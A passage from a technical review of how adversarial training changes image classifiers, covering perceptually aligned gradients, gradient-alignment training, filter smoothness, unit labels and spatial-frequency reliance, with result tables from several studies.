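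A third approach is to compare the gradient with a reference image. The reference in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) is the direction in which an image becomes more probable under the distribution of real images. The paper measures similarity with LPIPS, which compares two pictures by the activations they produce in a neural network. On CIFAR-10, similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then fell. The result depends on how good the reference is and on whether LPIPS, which was designed for photographs, also suits pictures of gradients.

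The correlation with edges needs no generative model, but it treats all edges alike, including those in the background. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) estimates, without using gradients, the number of dimensions of the set of images that a network accepts as examples of a concept. It finds that this number is lower for more robust networks. The estimate summarizes the gap between people and networks in a single number, but doesn't identify the visual features that cause it.

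### Training for aligned gradients

If robust networks have aligned gradients, a network trained to have aligned gradients might become robust. Ganz and colleagues tested this without using any adversarial examples. They added a term to the ordinary cross-entropy loss:

$$L_{\text{total}}(x,y) = L_{CE}(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{c=1}^{C}\left(1 - \frac{\nabla_x f_\theta(x)_c \cdot g(x,c)}{\|\nabla_x f_\theta(x)_c\|_2\,\|g(x,c)\|_2}\right)$$

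Here f_θ(x)_c is the score for class c, and g(x,c) is a reference gradient that shows how x should change to look more like class c. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the model's input gradient and the reference gradient, so the term is zero when they point the same way. Unlike the penalty above, this term constrains only the gradient's direction, not its size. The weight λ sets how much alignment counts relative to correct labels.

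Nobody knows the true reference gradients, so the team tried four substitutes. Three of them are simply the difference r − x between the training image x and a representative r of the class:

- One image: r is the same arbitrary training image of class c every time.
- Class mean: r is the average of all training images of class c.
- Nearest neighbour: r is whichever image in a sample from class c is closest to x, pixel by pixel.
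- Score-based: a diffusion model supplies the direction.

A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise step by step. To do this, it estimates the direction in which a noisy image x_t becomes more probable, either for images in general or for images of one class. By Bayes' rule, the difference between these directions is the one that makes class c more probable:

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(c \mid x_t) = \nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t \mid c) - \nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t)$$

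Ganz and colleagues used an intermediate noise level, because too little noise makes the two directions almost identical and too much gives a result that has little to do with the image. They trained a diffusion model for each dataset and calculated the reference gradients in advance.

The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer. Each cell shows the percentage accuracy on unaltered images, then under AutoAttack with an l2 budget of 0.5, then under AutoAttack with an l∞ budget of 8/255.

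| Training | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 80.5 / 0.9 / 0.0 |
| Aligned, one image | 79.5 / 46.6 / 13.5 | 78.1 / 15.5 / 0.2 |
| Aligned, class mean | 81.4 / 47.3 / 11.2 | 79.0 / 13.7 / 0.2 |
| Aligned, nearest neighbour | 80.7 / 42.1 / 7.5 | 79.0 / 13.9 / 0.2 |
| Aligned, score-based | 78.6 / 55.4 / 24.0 | 85.8 / 61.0 / 22.1 |
| Adversarial, l2 | 86.8 / 60.8 / 19.6 | 72.8 / 43.0 / 8.1 |
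| Adversarial, l∞ | 82.5 / 56.6 / 37.6 | 62.2 / 42.8 / 24.6 |

They also trained ResNet-18 on STL, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet. STL has larger images but only 5,000 for training, and they used an l∞ budget of 4/255 for it. On Tiny ImageNet, they compared aligned training only with standard training.

| Training | STL | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.6 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 74.4 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 61.2 / 2.4 / 0.0 |
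| Aligned, class mean | 70.7 / 58.9 / 33.7 | 58.9 / 19.9 / 2.8 | 50.0 / 19.2 / 3.1 |
| Aligned, score-based | 74.8 / 66.0 / 43.5 | 55.9 / 29.3 / 8.2 | 57.4 / 25.2 / 5.5 |
| Adversarial, l2 | 55.0 / 46.0 / 23.3 | 58.1 / 30.5 / 8.0 | – |
| Adversarial, l∞ | 54.9 / 46.3 / 28.3 | 52.9 / 26.3 / 14.6 | – |

All the aligned ResNets gain considerable robustness against l2 attacks, and those trained with score-based references come close to adversarial training. Against l∞ attacks, adversarial training with the l∞ norm is clearly better on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Ganz and colleagues suggest that their method works better against l2 attacks because cosine similarity is itself a Euclidean measure.

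On STL, aligned training beats adversarial training by about 20 points under l2 attack, but most of that gap is in ordinary accuracy. Aligned training is also about 20 points more accurate on unaltered images, and the score-based network keeps 88% of its correct answers under the attack, compared with 84% for the adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training is known to need a lot of data, and STL has very little. For the transformer, the advantage over l2 adversarial training is not only in ordinary accuracy, since 71% of correct answers survive, compared with 59%.

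Increasing λ made the gradients look more aligned and the networks more robust. Adding the alignment term to adversarial training also improved a ResNet-18's robustness by 0.9 points against the l2 attack it had trained on. Adding the term to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, improved a larger network's robustness by 2.2 points against the l∞ attack it had trained on and by 5.3 points against the l2 attack.

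It is less clear that the references help because of their perceptual content. The crude one-image reference points every image towards the same arbitrary cat or ship, yet ResNet-18 reaches 46.6% accuracy under l2 attack with it. If a gradient pointed towards a reference r from every possible image, the class score would depend only on the pixel-by-pixel distance to r. Such a score varies smoothly and its gradient looks like a faint picture of r, but it contains no information about shape beyond a fixed template. A smooth reference that means nothing to people would be a useful control, but the paper does not include one.

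### Whether the robustness is real

Training that acts directly on input gradients may cause gradient masking. The extra loss term applies only at the training images, so the gradient there could point in a harmless direction even if the gradient a short distance away points in a damaging one.

Most of the evidence suggests that useless gradients do not explain the networks' robustness. The networks kept much of their accuracy under AutoAttack, including its gradient-free random search. Accuracy also falls as expected when the attack budget grows. Doubling the l2 budget to 1 lowers the score-based ResNet-18's accuracy from 55.4% to 30.4%, and doubling the l∞ budget lowers it from 24.0% to 1.9%. Ganz and colleagues ran seven further attacks, including blur, reduced contrast and salt-and-pepper noise, and the score-based network did better than the l2 adversarially trained one on five of them.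 Following the score-based network's gradients over long distances also produces recognisable objects, which useless gradients would not do.

They did not report a transfer attack, which uses adversarial examples made for another network, or an attack designed against their method. A tailored attack might lower the robust accuracies, but it seems unlikely to reduce them to zero, since many different attacks failed to do so.

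### Later tests on ImageNet

Ganz and colleagues worked with small images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues noted the modest gains on Tiny ImageNet and tried a similar idea with Swin-B on full ImageNet, using a map of each photograph's edges as the reference gradient. Their network correctly classified 76.8% of unaltered images and 35.0% under AutoAttack at an l∞ budget of 4/255. Adversarial training gave 77.2% and 56.2%, so the edge-based method achieved about three fifths of the robustness with almost the same accuracy on unaltered images.

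They concluded that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness, but their failed attempts suggest a narrower claim. When they aligned the absolute value of the gradient with the edge map, training succeeded and the maps looked like the image, but the network was not robust. The network had learned gradients whose sign flipped from one pixel to the next, which a map of absolute values does not show. When they aligned the signed gradient of the loss, training did not converge. Only aligning the signed gradient of the class score worked. Edge-like maps are therefore not enough for robustness, and smoothness seems to be an important reason the successful version works.

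The team tested for gradient masking more thoroughly on the network with the penalty on gradient size than on the edge-trained network, for which they reported only AutoAttack. The network with the penalty had 63.6% accuracy on adversarial examples made for another network, compared with 54% under a direct PGD attack, and doubling the number of attack steps made almost no difference.

By late 2026 researchers still treated the link between robustness and recognisable gradients as established in both directions. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) cites it to explain why robust networks leak more about their training images. The study's more robust networks generally had more recognisable gradients, although some networks that leaked little under a standard attack also had structured gradients. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual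 Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained networks to find meaningful changes that would alter another classifier's decision. *DeepDefense* (2025) trains gradients to align with the input image itself, so that small changes in any other direction should barely affect the loss. In such a network, the gradient looks like the object because it was trained to, so the resemblance is not independent evidence of how the network recognises the object.

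### Shape, colour and texture in the gradient

Gradients that follow contours are consistent with adversarially trained networks relying on shape, but they are weak evidence for it. Sobel filters mark every sharp change in brightness, so stripes, fur and gravel count as edges along with the object's outline. A correlation of +0.56 could come from any mixture of texture edges and outlines. Zhang and Zhu's maps are more specific, because they show the object's contours even after style transfer has replaced its texture. But the results on edge drawings suggest that a network can be sensitive to contours without recognising objects by them.

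The generated images contain plenty of texture and colour. Santurkar and colleagues list "color, texture, stripes" among the features that change when they turn one class into another. Horses and zebras have almost the same build, and apples and oranges are both round, so each pair differs mostly in surface appearance. The gradients in these examples show that an adversarially trained network can still use texture when the task requires it, which agrees with the small fall in texture sensitivity that Kim and colleagues measured. Similarly, in the sketches, a person drew the outline and the gradient added surface detail.

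The gradient can also show reliance on the background. When Santurkar and colleagues trained the horse and zebra classifier against l∞ perturbations, it seemed to associate horses with blue sky, and the translation from zebra to horse failed.

The parts of an object are often arranged wrongly. Kaur and colleagues found that their images frequently lacked global coherence. Their picture of a solar dish, for example, contains several overlapping dishes. With little smoothing noise, the gradient scattered features of the class around the image, while more noise tended to produce a single object. Adversarially trained networks also show no improvement on Doshi and colleagues' anagram test. A picture can look like the target class because it has the right parts and surfaces, even if they don't form a plausible whole.

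Gradient alignment and the cue-conflict shape bias score don't always rise together either. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, similarity to the reference rises with robustness at first but falls in very robust networks, whereas the shape bias score keeps rising up to the largest perturbation budgets tested. The two results come from different networks and datasets, so they only weakly suggest that alignment and shape bias scores measure different things.

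A standard network's gradients are also hard to interpret for a more basic reason. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that these gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting the network's loss or accuracy. For example, adding the same function of the image to every class score can make each score's gradient look completely different, but the probabilities stay the same because they depend only on differences between scores. A noisy map and a clean one could therefore belong to two networks that make identical predictions on every image and have the same shape bias score and robustness.

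This objection applies to gradients of class scores. It doesn't apply to gradients of the loss, which depends only on the probabilities, or to images generated by minimising the loss, as in Santurkar and colleagues' work. It does apply to the alignment terms used by Ganz and colleagues and by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. The edge map is the same for every class, so a gradient that matches it doesn't indicate which changes would make the image look more like a cat than a dog.

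The edge-trained Swin-B would be a good model for a direct test because it has edge-like gradients and some robustness but has never trained on an adversarial example. It also works on full-size photographs, so researchers could run it on the cue-conflict images and silhouettes. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues don't report results for either set.

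## Filters, single units and spatial frequencies

Researchers have compared the weights and units of standard and adversarially trained networks, and measured how much each network depends on fine and coarse detail. Many of the results fit a popular explanation of why adversarially trained networks have higher cue-conflict scores: attacks exploit fine detail, and adversarial training makes a network ignore it and rely on coarse form. This explanation holds only if coarse detail and shape are nearly the same, and several experiments suggest they are not.

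### Smoother filters

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter responds strongly where the pixels match its pattern. Chen and colleagues measured how smooth these patterns are in their three matched pairs. They used total variation, which in its simplest form is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring weights:

$$\mathrm{TV}(w) = \sum_{i,j} \left( |w_{i+1,j} - w_{i,j}| + |w_{i,j+1} - w_{i,j}| \right)$$

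A row of weights 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. The second, smoother filter adds neighbouring pixels, so random differences between them largely cancel out. The table gives the average over each network's convolutional layers.

| Network | Standard | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 110.2 | 63.6 |
| GoogLeNet | 36.5 | 22.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 18.4 | 20.0 |

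Total variation fell by about 40% in AlexNet and GoogLeNet but rose by 9% in ResNet-50. The paper still describes the filters of adversarially trained networks as much smoother on average. In ResNet-50 that is true of the first layer, which has 7 by 7 filters. Its later filters are at most 3 by 3, which limits how smooth they can be. ResNet-50 also had the largest rise in cue-conflict score of the three, so a network can shift strongly towards shape answers without its filters becoming smoother in every layer.

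Total variation also falls if all of a filter's weights shrink in proportion, which leaves the pattern unchanged, so the visual comparison is a useful check. Chen and colleagues paired each of AlexNet's 64 first-layer filters with the most similar filter in the adversarially trained copy. The adversarially trained filters looked smoother and less varied, and the edge detectors among them were often black and white where the standard ones were coloured.

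The team tested whether smooth filters block noise by running ordinary photographs and slightly noisy copies through both AlexNets and measuring the total variation of each first-layer output. Noise made the standard network's outputs rougher but barely changed the adversarially trained network's. Most of the noise disappeared in the early layers.

This explains AlexNet's results on noisy images quite well, but not those of the other two networks. On ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, adversarial training raised AlexNet's accuracy from 10.8% to 56.0%. It lowered ResNet-50's from 45.7% to 33.6% and GoogLeNet's from 56.4% to 26.6%, even though GoogLeNet's filters had also become smoother. Smooth filters may well help block noise, but they don't guarantee that the whole network classifies noisy images more accurately.

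### What single units respond to

Chen and colleagues then used Network Dissection, a method that labels each unit (here, one output channel of a layer) with the concept it detects best. The method uses a collection of images in which people have outlined about 1,400 concepts, sorted into objects, parts, scenes, textures, colours and materials. It marks the region where a unit is highly active and compares it with the outlined region for each concept:

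$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area in both regions}}{\text{area in either region}}$$

If each region covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. The concept with the highest score becomes the unit's label.

After adversarial training, all three architectures had more colour and texture detectors and fewer object detectors. In GoogLeNet, colour detectors increased by 102% and texture detectors by 34%, while object detectors fell by 20% and part detectors by 26%. In AlexNet, colour detectors increased by 117% and texture detectors by only 7%, while object detectors fell by 28%. In all, 10% to 15% of the examined units changed to a colour or texture label, mostly in the later layers.

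The remaining object detectors also tended to respond to simpler things. The adversarially trained AlexNet had 30 fewer dog detectors and 13 fewer cat detectors than the standard one, but 40 more for sky and 12 more for ceilings. Its units were also more selective, each matching an average of 22.4 concepts with a score of at least 0.01, compared with 26.1 in the standard network.

These results seem to contradict the cue-conflict test, where the networks that gain texture detectors give more shape answers. A ResNet-50 trained only on Stylized-ImageNet, without adversarial examples, shows the same pattern. It answers mostly by shape but has more colour and texture detectors and fewer object and part detectors than a standard ResNet-50. Further training on ordinary ImageNet photographs reversed both changes, and the network then gave texture answers about 80% of the time.

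### Removing one unit at a time

To measure what each unit contributes to a decision, Chen and colleagues set the units' outputs to zero one at a time and reran the cue-conflict images. A unit's Shape score is the number of images that the network labelled by shape before the unit was zeroed but not afterwards. Its Texture score is the same count for images labelled by texture.

One AlexNet unit labelled "spiralled" had a Shape score of 18 and a Texture score of 22. It responded to circular patterns, including clocks and car wheels, and without it the network failed to recognise some clocks and cars by their shape. A "banded" unit in the adversarially trained AlexNet scored 17 for shape and 19 for texture, and helped the network recognise knives and bottles by both. A "cobwebbed" unit in the standard network matched its label more closely. It responded to animal fur and scored 3 for shape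 and 17 for texture.

A network with more "texture" units can still classify by shape, because a unit's label describes its best match among the available concepts, not its role in the decision. Network Dissection has labels for stripes and spirals but none for a single curve or a silhouette, so a unit that detects a long straight edge may be labelled "banded". The match can also be very loose, with overlap scores of only 0.057 for the "spiralled" unit and 0.041 for the "banded" unit. A "dog" detector may respond mainly to fur, so a network that loses object detectors does not necessarily lose sensitivity to shape. Later layers can also combine simple local patterns into an outline.

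On average, the standard AlexNet's texture-labelled units had Texture scores almost twice as high as their Shape scores, while in the adversarially trained copy the two were about equal. Chen and colleagues conclude that the adversarially trained units are generalists that contribute to both shape and texture answers. But the scores are raw counts of disrupted answers, and the standard AlexNet gives almost three texture answers for every shape answer, while the adversarially trained one gives almost two shape answers for every texture answer. Relative to these totals, removing a unit disrupts shape answers more often in the standard network and texture answers more often in the adversarially trained one. The rarer kind of answer may be easier to disrupt in each network, in which case the scores are weak evidence of whether a unit specialises in shape or texture.

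### Fine detail, coarse form and adversarial attacks

Any image is a sum of brightness waves, each with its own spatial frequency. A wave at 4 cycles per image has four pairs of light and dark bands across the picture. An image 224 pixels wide can hold at most 112 cycles. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, while high frequencies carry fine detail such as fur. A low-pass filter blurs the picture by keeping only the low frequencies, and a high-pass filter keeps only the high ones.

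Networks can learn to classify images from either low or high spatial frequencies alone. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested networks on strongly filtered ImageNet photographs. With only low frequencies left, the pictures looked like blobs of colour, but accuracy exceeded 30%. With only high frequencies left, they looked almost blank to people, but accuracy was about 50%. Because fine detail predicts the label so well, ordinary training does not push a network to ignore it.

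The team then measured how sensitive three CIFAR-10 networks were to each frequency. They added a single wave of fixed strength to 1,000 test images, counted the errors, and repeated this for every frequency and orientation. The standard network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. An adversarially trained network and one trained on images with random noise were far less sensitive to high frequencies, but somewhat more sensitive to the very lowest. When they added noise only at the lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as either of the others.

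This pattern fits the weakness of adversarially trained networks on fog and low contrast, which mainly alter low frequencies. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised accuracy on images with glass blur from 56.8% to 80.2% but lowered it on foggy images from 90.0% to 72.6%. The pattern also fits the higher cue-conflict score of the ResNet-50 trained on noisy images.

Yin and colleagues found a similar change in attacks when they ran PGD on each test image and examined the frequencies in the successful perturbations. Those against the standard network contained much more fine detail than natural images do, while those against the adversarially trained network were mostly low-frequency, as natural images are. The researchers suggest that this may also explain why the gradients of adversarially trained networks look meaningful, since programs that generate pictures of what a unit detects are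 often biased towards low frequencies to make the results recognisable.

Yin and colleagues argue that blurring the input is not enough to stop attacks, because the standard network is also easy to fool at most lower frequencies. Attackers who cannot use fine detail can make coarser changes instead. Yin and colleagues therefore expect defences based on JPEG compression, which discards much of the fine detail, to fail against a determined attacker.

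Frequencies alone do not fully describe an image change. Fog, for example, has a spatial structure that random noise with the same frequencies lacks. In a further experiment, Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average frequency content as fog. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency waves but worse at recognising objects in fog, with 46.3% accuracy on the heaviest fog compared with 74.3% for the standard network.

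Results on small images may not carry over to ImageNet either. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) calculated frequency sensitivity from input gradients and found that it depends on the dataset, the architecture and the training method.

Adversarial training shifts the preferences of single units only modestly towards low frequencies. In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) tested networks with small striped patches at ten frequencies, ten orientations and ten phases, and recorded which frequency each unit preferred. They used the layer whose responses best predicted those of cells in macaque V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Fewer units preferred high frequencies in adversarially trained ResNets than in standard ones, but many still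 preferred the highest frequency tested. The researchers also scored how closely the distribution of preferred frequencies matched that of macaque cells, with 1 meaning identical distributions. Adversarial training at an l2 budget of 3 raised ResNet-50's score from 0.763 to 0.817. Training at a small l∞ budget of 0.5/255 raised ResNet-18's score only from 0.771 to 0.790, less than the variation between repeated measurements.

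### Hybrid images

The cue-conflict test has a close counterpart for frequencies. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, combined the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another from a different class. If a tilde marks an image's frequency representation, the hybrid is

$$\tilde{I}_{\text{hybrid}} = M \odot \tilde{I}_{\text{low}} + (1-M) \odot \tilde{I}_{\text{high}}$$

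The mask M is 1 for frequencies up to a chosen mixing frequency and 0 above it, and ⊙ multiplies the values frequency by frequency. When the mixing frequency is very low, nearly the whole picture comes from the second photograph, and a network gives that photograph's label. As the mixing frequency rises, the network switches to the label of the first. Li and colleagues call the mixing frequency at which both labels are equally likely the reversal frequency. A lower reversal frequency means that the network needs fewer of the first photograph's low frequencies to give its label.

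One study compared 17 CIFAR-10 networks: six standard ones, seven adversarially trained ones, two trained to resist common corruptions, and two whose first step removes fine detail. The robust networks had lower reversal frequencies than the standard ones. Successful attacks on them also contained more low-frequency change, and the lower the frequencies, the larger the change an attacker needed.

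Part of that relation may hold by construction. One of the networks blurs every image before classifying it, which weakens fine-grained perturbations, so an attacker has to use larger and coarser changes. This makes the network more robust by the study's measure, the average size of the smallest successful change. But a network can improve on that measure and still have very low accuracy at a standard perturbation budget. For another network in the study, which the team trained to represent images similarly to mouse V1, attackers needed an average change of 3.09/255 instead of 1.34/255, still far below the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

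A network trained jointly on image classification and monkey V1 responses also became more robust. The average smallest change needed to fool it rose from 1.93/255 to 2.64/255, but the spatial frequencies of the attacks against it hardly changed. Li and colleagues suggest that monkey V1 encodes robust features besides low frequencies.

The relation was also looser on ImageNet. Both adversarially trained ImageNet networks followed the coarse photograph more readily than the standard network did, but resistance to common corruptions no longer depended on reversal frequency as it did for a series of blurred-input networks. Li and colleagues conclude that a simple division into low and high frequencies describes robustness less accurately for large images.

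### From low frequencies to shape answers

Gavrikov and colleagues extended the frequency account to the cue-conflict test. They plotted how power is distributed over frequencies in each image set and in ordinary photographs. The distribution for cue-conflict images is quite similar to that for photographs, so both fine texture and coarse form are available. In their view, a standard network uses the fine texture, while an adversarially trained one is less sensitive to it and relies on coarser information, including shape.

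Their claim that adversarial training hurts accuracy on images with unusual spectra holds for low-contrast and rotated images. But the ResNets improve slightly on edge drawings, and ResNet-50 improves from 49.1% to 53.4% on images with partly scrambled waves, which goes against the claim. The team presents the account as an intuition and notes that it does not explain why stylised images become harder for transformers and easier for ResNets.

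Filtered images test the account more directly. The table gives accuracy on these images before and after adversarial training with an l∞ budget of 4/255, averaged over several filter strengths.

| Network | High-pass images, % correct | Low-pass images, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 32.7 → 25.9 | 37.7 → 35.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 33.7 → 30.7 | 39.0 → 38.5 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 34.9 → 30.9 | 40.6 → 38.1 |
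| XCiT-S12 | 69.8 → 37.0 | 46.7 → 39.8 |
| People | 46.4 | 56.1 |

Accuracy on high-pass images fell in all four networks, most of all in the transformer. Accuracy on low-pass images did not rise, except for a gain of about a point in ResNet-50 at an l2 budget of 3. In these tests, the networks got worse at using fine detail without generally getting better at using coarse detail. Zhang and Zhu's very large gain on low-pass Caltech-256 images suggests that the effect depends on the images, the filter and the scoring.

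To correct for differences in overall accuracy among 48 ResNet-50s, Gavrikov and Keuper divided each network's accuracy on low-pass images by its accuracy on unaltered ones. They averaged this ratio over four filter strengths. Networks with a higher ratio tended to have a higher shape bias score, with a rank correlation of 0.66. But the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a lower ratio than the standard network (0.56 versus 0.63) and a higher shape bias score (81% versus 21%).

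A network can therefore strongly prefer shape without relying more on low frequencies. This makes sense because a sharp outline contains high frequencies as well as low ones, and a texture of broad stripes is mostly low-frequency. One reason shape-trained networks might remain easy to attack is that they may recognise shapes partly from fine detail that an attacker can change.

### Masking one band at a time

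*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed comparison between people and networks. It uses critical band masking, a method from hearing research that adds noise to one range of frequencies at a time. An observer's channel is the whole range of frequencies in which noise impairs object recognition.

The experiment used 1,100 ImageNet photographs from 16 everyday categories and went as follows:

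1. The researchers turned each photograph grey and reduced its contrast to 20%, so that strong noise would not push pixels beyond black or white.
2. They added random noise in one of seven bands, centred on 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 or 112 cycles per image. Each band was one octave wide, which means that its highest frequency was twice its lowest.
3. The noise had one of four strengths, with standard deviations from 0.02 to 0.16 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. With a condition without noise, this made 29 conditions.
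4. Fourteen people recruited online chose among 16 category buttons with no time limit, and 76 trained networks classified the same images.
5. For each band, the researchers found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%.

They converted these thresholds to a scale from 0, where even the strongest noise left accuracy above 50%, to 4, where the weakest noise was enough. They then fitted a bell curve to the seven values:

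$$f(x) = A\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

Here x is the band number, counted from 0. The peak position μ gives the channel's centre, 1.75 × 2^μ cycles per image. Neighbouring bands are one octave apart, so the curve's width at half its height, 2.355σ, is the channel's bandwidth in octaves. For people, μ was 4.5 and σ was 0.42, which gives a centre of 39.6 cycles per image and a bandwidth of 1.0 octave. Earlier studies found similarly narrow channels for letters and striped patterns.

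The networks' channels were much wider than the human channel. The paper reports bandwidths from 2.3 octaves for a vision transformer to 6.0 octaves for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Noise at frequencies that hardly affected people, both finer and coarser than the human channel, made the networks fail.

Across all the networks, those with narrower channels had higher cue-conflict scores. Bandwidth alone accounted for 29% of the variance in the scores, while bandwidth, centre and peak sensitivity together accounted for 51%. People fit the trend, with the narrowest channel and the highest score.

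Adversarial training raises the cue-conflict score, but Subramanian and colleagues found that it widens the spatial-frequency channel. Among the adversarially trained networks, those with wider channels and higher peak sensitivity were more robust. The three channel properties accounted for 66% of the variance in the networks' accuracy under white-box attacks, which use a network's own gradients.

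That attack was unusually strong, with an l∞ budget of 0.1, about six times the standard ImageNet limit of 4/255. When the team repeated the test at 4/255, bandwidth no longer correlated significantly with robustness among the adversarially trained networks. They suggest that even weak adversarial training protects almost fully against the smaller attack, so the networks hardly differ in robustness.

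The bandwidths are also less precise than they look. Each condition had only 30 to 40 images, so an accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about 8 percentage points, and each threshold can take only five values. The fitted curve for people is about 2 at two of the seven bands, 28 and 56 cycles per image, and almost zero at the others, so the one-octave width for people depends on two bands. Fitting each person separately gives an average width of 1.4 octaves. The networks' channels would still be wider than that, but by a smaller factor.

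The paper's figures for adversarially trained networks are not entirely consistent. The main text gives a bandwidth of 6.0 octaves for the network with an l2 budget of 1. According to the supplement, however, the networks with budgets of 1, 3 and 5 could not be tested, because they scored below 50% on the grey, low-contrast images even without noise. Its fitted bandwidths are 4.5 octaves without adversarial training, 3.9 at budgets of 0.03 and 0.05, 4.9 at 0.1 and 6.4 at 0.25. The channel therefore seems to widen only from a budget of 0.1, and the comparison may not include the most strongly trained networks, which have the highest cue-conflict scores.

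### Adding noise and removing detail

A simple frequency account predicts that adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to high-frequency noise, which would narrow its channel at the upper end. Yin and colleagues saw roughly this on CIFAR-10. The channel was wider on ImageNet, but this may not contradict the account, because the two kinds of test measure different things.

Removing a frequency band tests whether a network needs it, but a network that doesn't need a band can still be disrupted by noise added there. For example, a network might recognise a blurred cat without the fine detail, yet fail when noise covers the picture with misleading detail. Subramanian and colleagues note that the two methods give different results in people as well.

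Chen and colleagues' matched ResNet-50s show that the same network can depend less on fine detail and be more easily disrupted by noise. Adversarial training raised accuracy on two corruptions that destroy fine detail, from 71.1% to 83.8% on pixelated images and from 24.9% to 50.9% on images with glass blur. On Gaussian noise, which adds disturbance at all frequencies, accuracy fell from 45.7% to 33.6%. Defocus blur does not fit this pattern, since it also removes fine detail but accuracy on it fell from 52.4% to 37.4%.

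A greater dependence on low frequencies could also widen the channel at its lower end. Coarse noise should do more harm to a network that relies more on coarse information, and Yin and colleagues found this at the lowest frequencies.

The low contrast of the test images is probably also part of the explanation. Adversarially trained networks do badly at low contrast, so their accuracy without noise is closer to the 50% threshold. If one network is right 85% of the time without noise and another 55%, the first can lose 35 percentage points before it reaches the threshold, and the second only 5. Even weak noise in almost any frequency band is enough to push the second network below the threshold, so its channel looks wide whatever frequencies it uses.

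Gavrikov and Keuper corrected for this by dividing each network's accuracy under noise by its accuracy on the same low-contrast images without noise. They also used the full ImageNet validation set and all 1,000 classes. With these changes, the adversarially trained ResNet-50s clustered at the narrowest bandwidths, the opposite of the earlier result, although Subramanian and colleagues had found little change when they tried a similar correction on some of their networks. Gavrikov and Keuper are inconsistent about how bandwidth relates to robustness. They write in one passage that narrower channels go with greater robustness, but state the reverse in their summary. Peak sensitivity was close to its maximum for most networks, which they take as a sign of a problem in the test. It is therefore doubtful that adversarial training widens the channel.

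The human results are a more lasting problem for the idea that low frequencies correspond to shape. People choose the shape label about 96% of the time, but their channel is centred on 39.6 cycles per image, not on the lowest frequencies. In an image 224 pixels wide, one cycle at that frequency covers less than six pixels, fine enough to locate the edge of a leg or a handle. An image reduced to frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image shows only a few broad patches.

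### Training networks towards a frequency band

If relying on particular spatial frequencies makes a network robust, training a network to rely on them should make it robust too. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, after finding apparently strong support for the idea. They began with networks trained to match brain scans of people looking at pictures, which makes the networks somewhat harder to attack. They estimated which frequencies each network relied on by measuring how the power of successful attacks was distributed across frequencies.

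Across these networks and their controls, robustness had a rank correlation of 0.98 with reliance on the human channel (28 to 56 cycles per image). The correlation was 0.87 for reliance on frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image and −0.81 for reliance on the finest detail (56 to 112 cycles per image). Judging by these correlations alone, the robustness would seem to come from the human channel.

The researchers then trained new networks without brain data. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they kept one frequency band intact and scrambled the phases of all other frequencies. A wave's phase is its position in the picture, so scrambling leaves the same amount of detail at each frequency but destroys the forms that the waves make together. A network has to use the intact band to recognise these images. The researchers trained five networks for each setting and attacked them with PGD at several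 l∞ budgets.

Training the networks to rely on the human channel made them less robust, and scrambling more images reduced their robustness further. The attack frequencies confirmed that reliance on the channel had increased as intended. Training the networks to rely on low frequencies left them about as robust as ordinary training did, or slightly more so. Training them to rely on both bands, which resembled the pattern in the brain-guided networks more closely, also made them less robust than ordinary training did.

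The low-frequency training shifted reliance toward low frequencies much further than the brain data had, but it improved robustness less. If low frequencies were the main cause, the larger shift should have improved robustness at least as much. Shao and colleagues conclude that the change in frequencies is mostly a by-product of learning more human-like representations.

In the reverse experiment, they scrambled only one band. Robustness fell when they scrambled the human channel, and fell more when they instead scrambled frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image. Coarse information therefore contributes to robustness, even though training a network to rely on it adds little.

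None of these networks was trained on adversarial examples, so the experiment does not rule out that losing fine detail contributes to the robustness of adversarially trained networks. But it shows that frequency reliance and robustness can correlate almost perfectly without one causing the other. The correlations that Li and colleagues and Subramanian and colleagues found may therefore not be causal either. Adversarial training may produce both robustness and a preference for coarse detail, and a network pushed towards coarse detail by other means would not necessarily become robust.

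## Mathematical accounts of the link

Adversarial training changes a network's robustness, gradients and cue preferences together, so it is hard to tell what causes what. A mathematical model with a few features avoids this problem because its designer sets how useful and how fragile each feature is. Such models explain quite well why adversarial training changes the features a classifier uses. However, none of them contains shapes or textures, so applying them to shape requires a further assumption.

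### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task with two equally likely labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example has one strong feature, x₁, and d weak ones:

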